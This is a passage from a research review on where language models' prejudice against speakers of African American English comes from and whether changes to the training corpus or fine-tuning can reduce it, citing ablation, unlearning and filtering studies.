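Because the models train on the same amount of text, the one trained without Reddit sees more web pages, books and code, so the experiment compares Reddit with that mixture. It can also understate the effect of a kind of text. If the same jokes about AAE appear on other websites, removing Reddit leaves those copies in place. Removing Reddit could also leave the prejudice unchanged if its everyday AAE and its mockery of AAE have large but opposite effects.

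The main obstacle to testing this is the amount of computation required. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text. A model with about 1.2 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 20 days on one graphics processor that performs 400 trillion a second. The original OLMo 7B, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, needed almost 150 times as many operations. A careful study also has to train each version several times with different seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training text. Itzhak and colleagues said they didn't pretrain any models for their study of cognitive biases because of the cost.

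### Why GPT-2 and T5 are a poor comparison

Comparing existing models costs much less, but they differ in more than their training text. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, RoBERTa fills in gaps using the words on both sides, and T5 uses one component to process the input and another to produce the output. Hofmann and colleagues had to calculate the probabilities of the adjectives differently for different models.

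The differences in prejudice between models are also fairly small. T5's agreement with the stereotypes of 1933 was only about 0.05 higher than GPT-2's, while each model's own scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08 across prompts and sets of tweets, so rewording the prompt could change the score more than switching models. The job associations varied more. Switching from SAE to AAE lowered the average score for an occupation by 0.087 in RoBERTa and only 0.016 in T5, but the reason could be the training text, the model's design or its size. The *Nature* article observes that prejudice varies between models with different corpora, but this is weak evidence that the corpus is responsible.

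Similarities between models are no easier to interpret. *Introducing talkie*, which presents a model trained only on text from before 1931, points out that modern models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. GPT-2 and T5 may share a prejudice because both were trained on the same kinds of web page. This possibility weakens one argument for the third view, that similar prejudice in models with different corpora suggests no particular source is to blame.

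Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, removed most of these differences. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 versions of the training text (which they call recipes), 14 model sizes and three seeds, and kept the design the same at each size. The recipes include C4, FineWeb-Edu, Dolma, several filtered web corpora, and versions of Dolma without Reddit, without code, without code and mathematics, or without Flan, a collection of instructions and answers. They released all the models, so others can test them without paying for the training.

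### Overt biases appear early and follow the corpus

In their November 2026 study, Yahia and colleagues tested the largest DataDecide models, along with copies of other models saved at many points in training. They examined more than 780 of these copies, called checkpoints, in all.

They mainly used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which contain 1,677 and 2,106 test items. Each item includes a stereotyped sentence and a counterpart that contradicts the stereotype. One sentence is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and its counterpart has "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of items in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable for its length:

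$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\log p(s_i)}{b(s_i)}>\frac{\log p(a_i)}{b(a_i)}\right]$$

Here *s* is the stereotyped sentence, *a* is its counterpart, *b* is a sentence's length in bytes, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model with no preference should score about 50 percent.

In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the scores rose fastest during the first 6.82 percent of pretraining and changed little afterwards. In a separate run with more closely spaced checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1 percent before training to 55.9 percent after 10,000 steps, about half a percent of the full pretraining run. The untrained model scored 20.7 percent on religion and 56.9 percent on gender, although it had learned nothing about either. Fifty percent is evidently not a neutral point for every kind of bias,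 so comparing two models is safer than interpreting one score.

Yahia and colleagues then checked whether these preferences matched the training text. For each item, they used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. In the example, they compared how often "lazy" and "diligent" appear within 40 words of "Italy". They allowed for word frequency and sentence length. At the start of training, these links did not correlate with the model's preferences, but from step 2,000 onward the correlation was positive on both benchmarks, in OLMo 2 1B and in Pythia 1B, a model trained on The Pile.

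Someone studying dialect could make the same comparison with "he be" in place of "Italy". A positive correlation would support the idea that the prejudice comes from the pretraining text, but it couldn't show which part of the text, because two words that appear together count equally whether they are in a novel, a parody or a news report.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced one overt bias from the corpus to a finished chatbot. They took up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than 3 million texts about people in these jobs.

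The researchers measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 0.25 in Dolma (a 75–25 split) and 0.35 in the base model's texts (85–15), so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its corpus. Training on instructions reduced the distance to 0.21. Further training on preferences raised it to 0.25, matching Dolma, but this version wrote about women too often in most occupations. It still increased women's share least in jobs that people associate with men, such as manual labor.

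Thaler and colleagues removed no text, so their results are correlational. They also had to prompt the base model with unfinished sentences and the other versions with questions, and this difference may account for some of the change.

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training had less effect on probabilities. In OLMo 2, it strengthened stereotypes about professions by 14.1 percent, while in Llama 3.2 it weakened them by 8.9 percent. They also disrupted a model's representation of the group a sentence named, then restored it with internal signals copied from the same model before or after post-training. Signals from either version restored the stereotyped preference about equally well. For these biases, post-training seems to leave the underlying associations in place even when it changes what the model writes. If dialect prejudice works the same way, most of it should already be present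 after pretraining, which would contradict the idea that each stage adds its own share.

### Removing Reddit made little difference

The model trained on the full version of Dolma scored 56.17 percent on CrowS-Pairs and 60.97 percent on StereoSet. The table gives the change in percentage points after each removal, calculated from the scores Yahia and colleagues report.

| Text removed from Dolma | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
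|---|---|---|
| Reddit | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Code | +0.90 | +0.62 |
| Code and mathematics | +0.30 | +0.62 |
| Flan | −0.89 | +0.43 |

Removing Reddit changed both scores less than removing code did. Code contains few stereotypes about people, so changes of this size probably come from chance or from the extra weight on the remaining text. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50 percent on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. If Reddit were a major source of racial bias, both race scores should have fallen.

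To see how much scores vary by chance, Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their random seeds. The table compares the standard deviation of scores across the ten versions with that across the 25 DataDecide recipes, in percentage points.

| Score | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
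| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, race | 1.10 | 1.76 |

On the CrowS-Pairs race items, changing the seed made almost as much difference as changing the training text. A real effect of the text is more plausible on StereoSet. The comparison is imperfect because the Pythia models are smaller and were trained on a different corpus, and Yahia and colleagues tested each recipe with only one seed.

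Still, the seed results give a rough standard for judging the other changes. If the seed alone gives each model's overall CrowS-Pairs score a standard deviation of 1.21, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7. The change after removing Reddit was far smaller.

Some filters had larger effects. Keeping only the 10 percent of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one web corpus, Falcon+CC, and lowered it by 1.85 points on another, DCLM-Baseline. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the rise is more likely to be real, because keeping the top 20 percent of Falcon+CC also raised the score by 2.39 points, and using the original version of the classifier raised it by 3.04. The filter may have worked differently on DCLM-Baseline because that corpus had already been filtered for quality.

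The largest change came from a classifier that rates how educational a page is. Keeping the top 10 percent of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.75 points, and keeping only the top 3 percent lowered it by 7.15. The StereoSet score fell by 1.62 and 1.95 points, respectively. Drops this large, which grew with the stricter filter, are hard to attribute to the random seed. So the choice of text probably can change overt bias, even though removing Reddit did not clearly do so. But FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered with the same classifier, had one of the smallest shares of AAE among the corpora Deas and colleagues examined. A filter could therefore reduce stereotypes about named groups while removing nearly everything dialect speakers wrote.

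### Naming a group is a different test

These results can't show whether removing a source changes dialect prejudice. The benchmark sentences name the group, as in "Italy" or "old people", so they measure overt bias, and covert bias often follows a different pattern. In the 2024 tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models showed less overt prejudice against African Americans but more covert prejudice against speakers of African American English.

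The relationship also differs between dialects. Bui and colleagues compared naming a German dialect with writing in it, and the amount of bias differed significantly in 44 of 60 word-association tests. Naming the dialect usually brought out more bias, whereas naming African Americans had brought out less than writing in AAE. A recipe's CrowS-Pairs score therefore gives little idea of how a model trained on it would judge someone who writes "he be tired". Removing Reddit might greatly reduce dialect prejudice, or increase it, without changing the score on either benchmark.

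### Estimating a source's effect by unlearning it

Before DataDecide made so many models available, Isonuma and Titov proposed a way to estimate the effect of a source without retraining. Their method, UnTrac, starts with a finished model and runs training in reverse on text from one source. It moves the parameters along the gradient instead of against it, which makes the model worse at predicting that source:

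$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}+\eta\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_{i-1})$$

Here *zᵢ* is the text used at step *i*, and *η* sets the size of the step. After one pass through a sample of the source, the researcher measures how much the model's loss on the test text has changed. In a variant called UnTrac-Inv, the model unlearns the test text instead, and the researcher measures which sources it then predicts worse. This variant needs only one round of unlearning, however many sources there are.

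Isonuma and Titov tested this on OPT-125M, a small model, with eight pretraining datasets: BookCorpus, CC-Stories, CCNewsV2, Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, OpenWebText2, Wikipedia, and Pile-CC, a set of web pages. They also retrained the model without each dataset in turn to compare the estimates with the real effects. The table gives the correlations (1 would be a perfect match) when all eight datasets were the same size.

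| Method | Toxic text | Gender bias | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The influence functions in the table use one of the two approximations the researchers tried. UnTrac did better on all three tests, but its correlation of 0.42 on toxic text means its estimates account for only about 18 percent of the variation in the real effects. Retraining showed that Pile-CC and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, contributed most to toxic text. The old books from Project Gutenberg did not stand out.

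Unlearning Reddit might damage a model's grasp of informal English in general, and that alone could change its judgments of AAE writers. Isonuma and Titov tested a related problem, whether unlearning one task would damage unrelated tasks that needed answers in the same format. UnTrac still ranked the related tasks as more influential, as retraining did. A study of dialect would need its own check, such as measuring how well the model predicts AAE before and after unlearning. It would also need some retraining, since Isonuma and Titov don't claim that UnTrac is ready for practical use without it.

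### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model only on old books, instead of removing them from a modern corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several similar projects. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, TypewriterLM, which was built to have no knowledge of later events.

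| Model | Parameters | Training text | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | up to 1.2 billion | books and documents from London | 1800 to 1875 |

Of these models, talkie is the most useful for studying prejudice because its developers also trained a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the page where they publish the models, says the counterpart is meant for controlled comparisons. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested either model for dialect prejudice.

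The talkie corpus ends two years before the 1933 survey of American stereotypes, so it should reflect the attitudes of that time. If the early models agreed with the 1933 survey because they had learned from old books, talkie should agree with it more strongly than its modern counterpart. If both agree equally well, the match is weak evidence about the age of the text.

The test would need dialect features that are common in text from before 1931. Habitual "be" and "finna" are probably rare there, so talkie might not react to them even if it is very prejudiced against Black speakers. "Ain't", a missing "is" and literary spellings such as "dat" would make a fairer test. Scanning errors could also interfere. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that talkie's developers used older text-recognition software because newer AI systems can insert modern facts into historical pages. The older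 software makes many spelling mistakes, so an odd spelling may be a weaker sign of dialect for talkie than for a modern model.

Even a clear result would show only that old text is enough to create the prejudice. Models trained on the web could still have learned it from somewhere else, and only removing the old text from a web corpus would test that.

### Probing the DataDecide models for dialect prejudice

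Researchers could already run matched guise probing on the DataDecide models, though no published study appears to have done so. Magnusson and colleagues trained every recipe with three seeds at the largest size, about a billion parameters, which gives 75 models. With the 2,019 pairs of tweets and nine prompts from the original study, each model would process 36,342 inputs. Running all 75 models would take less than a hundredth of the computation needed to train one of them. The models should be large enough to show the prejudice, since much smaller versions of GPT-2 did.

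Smaller DataDecide models would be less reliable because their second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned training. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) also found that the last released checkpoints of the 750-million-parameter models are only about 41 percent of the way through training.

The three seeds would show how large a difference between recipes must be to stand out from seed variation. Nobody has measured how much dialect prejudice varies between seeds, so the figures here are invented. Suppose stereotype strength averages 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. The difference between two recipes, averaged over three seeds each, would then have a standard error of 0.010 × √(2/3), or about 0.008. A researcher who estimated the seed variation from all 25 recipes could distinguish a drop of about 0.016, or two standard errors, from that variation. Removing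 Reddit would therefore have to cut the prejudice by about a sixth to be detected.

The recipes would be most useful for testing the second view, that a shortage of AAE causes the prejudice. Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up a much larger share of Dolma than of FineWeb-Edu. If the view is right, the FineWeb-Edu models should be clearly more prejudiced than the Dolma models. Such a gap wouldn't prove the view, since the two corpora differ in many other ways, but finding no gap would count heavily against it.

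The recipes would test the first view less well, because none of them leaves out only parody or old fiction. Removing Reddit comes closest, but it also removes ordinary dialect writing. To separate the two effects, someone would have to sort Reddit's dialect posts into mocking and ordinary ones, then train new models that each leave out one group.

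## Can better selection of training text reduce the prejudice?

Developers could remove demeaning portrayals of dialect speakers from a training corpus, keep the portrayals but label them, stop filters from discarding dialect, or add ordinary writing and speech by dialect speakers. No published study seems to have tried any of these changes and then measured prejudice against dialect speakers. The available evidence comes instead from experiments on toxic text and on bias against named groups.

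| Change to the corpus | View it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove demeaning portrayals | Demeaning portrayals | Finding them without deleting literature and history |
| Label them | Demeaning portrayals | Working out what kind of text each document is |
| Correct the filters | Selection of text | Testing filters on dialect, and letting some mockery back in |
| Add ordinary dialect text | Selection of text | Collecting enough of it with people's consent |

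If the prejudice has no single source, each change would help only a little.

### Removing demeaning portrayals

The closest thing to a working procedure comes from IBM, where Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed it for *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They applied it to sentences from more than 3 million Common Crawl documents, in four steps:

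1. Search for 97 keywords that name groups, in ten classes such as race, nationality and disability.
2. Use a classifier to discard matches that don't describe people, such as "Asian cuisine" or "blind date".
3. Use a second classifier to label how each remaining sentence regards the group: positively, neutrally or negatively.
4. Delete negative sentences until they make up at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group.

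To find the words that carry a stereotype, the researchers scored each word *w* for each group *a* and each kind of regard *r*:

$$\min\left(\frac{p(w\mid a)}{\overline{p(w\mid a)}},\ \frac{p(r\mid w,a)}{1/3}\right)$$

The first fraction is how often the word appears in sentences about the group, divided by its average across similar groups. The second is the share of those sentences labeled as having regard *r*, divided by one third, the average share for three labels. Suppose a word is four times as common in sentences about one group as in sentences about the average group, and 70 percent of those sentences are negative. The fractions are 4 and 2.1, and the word's score for negative regard is the smaller one, 2.1. A word therefore scores high for negative regard only if it is distinctive of the group and the sentences containing it are mostly negative.

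Deleting the negative sentences greatly weakened some associations. The table shows each word's probability in sentences about the group after the deletion, as a percentage of its probability before.

| Group | Word | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| White | "supremacist" | 19% |
| White | "racists" | 18% |
| Arab | "terrorist" | 46% |
| Arab | "assaults" | 26% |
| Arab | "generosity", "hospitality" | up to 112% |

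Much of this follows from arithmetic. Just over 20 percent of the sentences about white people were negative. If 200 of 1,000 sentences are negative, limiting negative sentences to 1 percent of the total leaves 8 of them and the 800 others. A word that appeared only in negative sentences would then fall to about 5 percent of its earlier probability. "Supremacist" fell less because it also appears in neutral sentences, which the procedure keeps. Because of the cost, Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered corpus, so the figures describe only the corpus itself.

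Their procedure would miss most text that demeans dialect speakers without naming them. The search begins with group names, so it would miss a forum post that uses "dat be" to make someone look stupid. It also examines one sentence at a time. If a character speaks in dialect and the narrator calls him ignorant in the next sentence, neither sentence needs to contain a keyword.

A version for dialect would have to first find dialect features, then classify how a longer passage portrays the speaker. Existing dialect classifiers make many mistakes on web pages, and AAE speakers disagree about which texts are stereotypical. Udagawa and colleagues trained their regard classifier on labels from Mixtral, a language model, and acknowledge that its judgments may be biased. If such a model associates AAE with ignorance, it might label ordinary AAE as negative, and the procedure would then delete the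 writing it was meant to protect.

Removing toxic text can reduce bias in small models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Classifiers marked 3.39 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model with those sentences removed, one with the same number of harmless sentences removed instead, and one with the toxic sentences rewritten politely by a Llama model.

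Dropping the toxic sentences clearly lowered bias and slightly reduced the model's language ability. Dropping harmless sentences reduced ability by a similar amount but did not lower bias as much, so the smaller corpus doesn't explain the result. Rewriting lowered bias surprisingly little, possibly because it brought Llama's own biases into the corpus.

Each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older and larger model of a similar kind. Testing removal for dialect the same way would therefore take relatively little computing time. But Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which name the groups rather than present their dialects. Toxicity classifiers also tend to rate AAE as more toxic, so the same removal might take out ordinary dialect.

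The main objection to removing prejudiced text is that it could also delete Black literature and the historical record. A filter that can't distinguish Chesnutt's ironic stories from plantation stories would discard both. In the IBM data, the words that marked negative regard for Black people included "breathe", "shot", "cops" and "killing". Many of the sentences containing these words are probably reports of police killing Black people, and removing them would leave a model with less information about racism.

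Existing filters have this problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 Common Crawl sentences for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those that pretraining filters flagged. One flagged sentence was about a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure doesn't measure the filters' usual error rate.

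Defenders of removal can reply that developers could keep one copy of each repeated parody, which would weaken the association and still leave the model something to learn from. Developers could also exempt known works by Black authors and have people review borderline passages, though this would work only for a few thousand influential documents, not for millions.

### When exposure helps later correction

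A model may need to see contempt during training to recognize it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points from one version to the next. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic.

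One of these was steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. The researchers found a direction in those signals that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the signals toward the harmless side. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' answers to prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Correction | Without 4chan | With 10% 4chan |
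|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but after any of the corrections, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Tests of its internal signals suggest that this was because it separated toxic from harmless text more clearly, so a correction could target toxicity more precisely. Strong steering made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

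This is consistent with the result from Trhlik and colleagues, who tested models without any later correction. In both experiments, more toxic text made the uncorrected model worse.

Whether a model benefits from exposure to text that mocks a dialect depends on whether someone corrects the prejudice it learns. Training on human preferences did not significantly reduce covert prejudice in GPT-3.5, so leaving parody in the corpus and relying on ordinary post-training is risky. Steering could target the prejudice directly, but the direction that represents contempt for AAE speakers in a model's signals may be similar to the one that represents AAE. Pushing against the contempt might then also damage the model's understanding of the dialect.

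*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests why filtering works for some things and not others. Filtering out text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, even when people tried to restore it. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while toxicity does not. By that reasoning, filtering would remove dialect prejudice only if the prejudice also came from a small subset of documents, as the first view predicts.

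### Keeping the text and labeling it

A developer could put a label in front of a parody instead of deleting it, such as "Parody of African American English, written by outsiders." The label on a novel could give its author and date, and the label on song lyrics could identify them as a performance. This would keep Chesnutt's stories in the corpus and help a model distinguish a character's views from the author's.

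The best available evidence again concerns toxicity. Li and colleagues included two labeling methods from a 2023 study in their comparison. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The researcher then starts each prompt to the finished model with the label for harmless text.

| Training text | Prompts about groups | Prompts chosen to provoke toxicity |
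|---|---|---|
| C4, no labels | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| Numerical labels | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| Labels in words | 19.0 | 30.1 |

Labels roughly halved toxicity on the first set of prompts but made little difference on the second. They also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Labels might work less well for dialect because they need to be present when the model is used. An employer who pastes in an applicant's message won't add a label saying it isn't a parody. Without one, the model might still respond as it learned to from the unlabeled dialect in its training text, including every parody the developers failed to find. Labeling books and lyrics by source is fairly easy, but parodies on the open web are as hard to find for labeling as for removal.

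### Correcting the filters

Developers can test whether a filter discards ordinary dialect by running it on matched AAE and SAE texts before using it. If it does, they can set a separate cutoff for each dialect, retrain the classifier with labels from dialect speakers, or switch to another filter. These steps need little computation compared with training a model.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) warned that filtering with the hate speech detector Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse at handling text by people who aren't white. Changing the filter can greatly change what a corpus loses. Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 99.3 percent of them, and the toxicity classifier used for Dolma had flagged 8.1 percent. That comparison concerns named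 groups, but developers could run the same check on dialect.

Repairing the filter can't by itself make AAE common in the training text, because the dialect is scarce even in the version of C4 without a block list. It would also let some mockery back in. On the second view, the extra everyday writing would more than make up for the mockery, but nobody has trained a model on each version and compared the two models' prejudice.

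Developers also have little incentive to keep dialect. They often judge a filter by how well a model trained on the filtered text does on standard benchmarks, and Deas and colleagues note that these are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter could therefore discard all AAE without lowering the model's score. Deas and colleagues recommend adding dialect to the benchmarks as well as the training corpora.

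### Adding ordinary writing and speech

Interviews are probably the best available source of everyday AAE. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains 272 transcribed interviews with speakers born between 1890 and 2005. The version that Dunlap and McCoy used has about 6.5 million characters, or 1.6 million tokens at four characters per token. That is 0.0016 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus. Developers would have to repeat the interviews about 600 times to make them 1 percent of the text, and a model might memorize them after that much repetition.

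Dialect makes up only a small part of a corpus, so it would take relatively little new text to change the overall character of the dialect text. Dolma may contain about 1.3 million genuine AAE documents. Suppose that a tenth of them, 130,000, are demeaning. Adding 1.3 million ordinary AAE documents would halve that share to 5 percent. Deleting 65,000 of the demeaning ones would reduce it to 5.3 percent. Removal therefore involves far fewer documents, provided that developers can find the demeaning ones.

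In one experiment, adding text helped more than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how training text about AI systems affects models' behavior. Adding synthetic documents with positive content about AI produced most of the improvement. Also filtering the existing text about AI brought marginal gains in most settings, and none when the researchers added the documents in a final stage of training. The result shows that new text can sometimes outweigh text that stays in the corpus, although giving a model positive descriptions of AI is quite different from teaching it to judge people fairly.

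Synthetic AAE would be much cheaper than interviews, but it could reproduce the caricature, as the life stories that models wrote for Dunlap and McCoy did. Better prompts may help. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave three models examples of real AAE and prompted them to continue interviews and tweets. Black American annotators found the results about as authentic as real interview transcripts, and neither mocking nor offensive. But short continuations leave less room for a stereotyped plot than longer texts, which someone would still need to check.

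Collecting real text raises the question of consent. A person who agrees to an interview about language hasn't necessarily agreed to help train a commercial chatbot, and family stories can identify people even without names. Deas and colleagues warn that adding AAE text to training data without its speakers' consent and involvement could increase privacy risks or spread misrepresentations. Matlin and colleagues add that showing a document to be useful doesn't give anyone permission to train on it.

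Developers could pay contributors, remove private details and let speakers help decide what to include. This would be slow and expensive, and it would not fully solve the problem, because developers can't easily remove a contributor's words from a trained model if that person later withdraws consent.

Another objection is that many AAE speakers don't want chatbots to use the dialect. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) compared nine text chatbots that used AAE to different degrees with one that used SAE. AAE-speaking students rated the SAE version best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The strongest AAE versions relied heavily on altered spellings, which the researchers think made them seem exaggerated. When the chatbots spoke aloud, however, students preferred an African American voice, particularly with SAE wording.

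Only 12 students rated the text versions and 8 rated the spoken ones, but a much larger study also found a preference for SAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers answered questions about short videos, with suggestions from an AAE assistant and an SAE one. They trusted the SAE assistant more and accepted its suggestions more often. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans, who mostly wanted SAE in formal settings, were more open to AAE in casual ones, and valued being able to choose.

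These preferences concern what a chatbot writes. Adding AAE to its training text could help it understand AAE speakers and judge them fairly, even if it always replies in SAE. Developers would need to check that the added text doesn't change the replies in ways users dislike. Letting users choose the dialect of the replies would address most of the objection.

### Using attribution to choose the text

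Data attribution could help developers decide which text to remove or add. Matlin and colleagues argued that it should guide pretraining, but not by simply deleting the highest-scoring documents. Those scores apply to one training run, and text that shaped a model early in training may matter little later. Researchers should instead work out what the influential documents have in common, turn that into a rule, and test the rule on a different corpus.

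For dialect, attribution might show that prejudice comes mainly from passages in which a narrator's insult directly follows dialect speech. A small classifier could learn to find such passages, and developers could then use it on other corpora without repeating the attribution. The proposal would require several kinds of evidence:

- The rule has to predict results on text that the researchers did not use to find it.
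- Models trained with and without the selected text have to differ in prejudice, with no unacceptable loss in language ability, safety or, for this purpose, dialect comprehension.
- The rule has to work better than a cheaper method with the same total computing budget, including what the researchers spent on attribution.

The budget condition is hard to meet because a simple search for dialect near insulting words takes very little computation. Attribution would have to find something that this search misses. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat simpler selection methods on new corpora. They ran no experiments. In the toxicity work they cite, passages chosen with a small model also helped larger ones, but all the models trained on the same text, so it isn't known whether the approach would work on another corpus.

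Attribution is most likely to be worth the effort when a source contains both text that reduces the prejudice and text that increases it. Reddit might be such a source, because it has both everyday posts in AAE and posts that mock AAE. Attribution scores might show which posts to keep.

### Repairing a finished model

Changing the corpus means retraining the model from scratch. For the original OLMo 7B, that would take about eight years on one fast graphics processor. Repairing an existing model takes far less computation and doesn't require the corpus, but it has to be done again for each new model.

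Kondapally and colleagues tried counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same ratings to two texts that differ only in dialect. They used 80 percent of their 2,019 tweet pairs, about 1,600, to train Llama 3.1 8B, and divided the rest equally between choosing settings and testing. For each of 12 traits, they trained the model to give both tweets the rating that the original model had given the Standard American English tweet. They trained only a small set of added parameters.

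Before fine-tuning, the average normalized difference between paired ratings was 0.27 for incoherence and 0.23 for rudeness, where 0 would mean identical ratings. To measure the effect of the repair, the researchers used Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences:

$$d=\frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

When the model rated tweets one at a time, fine-tuning reduced the size of *d* for half the traits, including laziness and incoherence, and increased it for others, including aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but according to its detailed results, the gaps for both grew. When the model compared two tweets side by side, the gap shrank for 4 traits and grew for 8.

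Some of the increases may come from how *d* is calculated, which is by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation. If fine-tuning made the ratings more consistent, *d* could rise even as the average difference shrank. For example, if the average difference fell from 0.20 to 0.10 rating points and the standard deviation fell from 0.50 to 0.20, *d* would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The average differences would therefore be a useful check.

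Instructing the model to be fair sometimes reduced bias more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied with the instruction's wording and from one run to the next.

Even complete success on this test wouldn't show that the association was gone. The test tweets were new, but the traits and rating task were the same as in training, so a model could learn to do well on this task alone. It could also close the gap by giving every tweet nearly the same score. Equal ratings can also hide unequal probabilities, since the original Llama sometimes gave both tweets the same rating but assigned that rating a higher probability for the tweet in SAE. The mixed results in side-by-side comparisons suggest that much of the association remained.

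A better test would use matched guise probing on the repaired model, with adjectives, jobs and criminal cases that weren't part of the fine-tuning. Researchers could then train the model a little further on unrelated text and measure again. If the prejudice came back, the repair had only hidden it. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which preference training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it, and in which later fine-tuning accidentally undid safety training. Researchers should test a model trained on a better corpus the same way, because its developers could also have changed its answers without removing the association.
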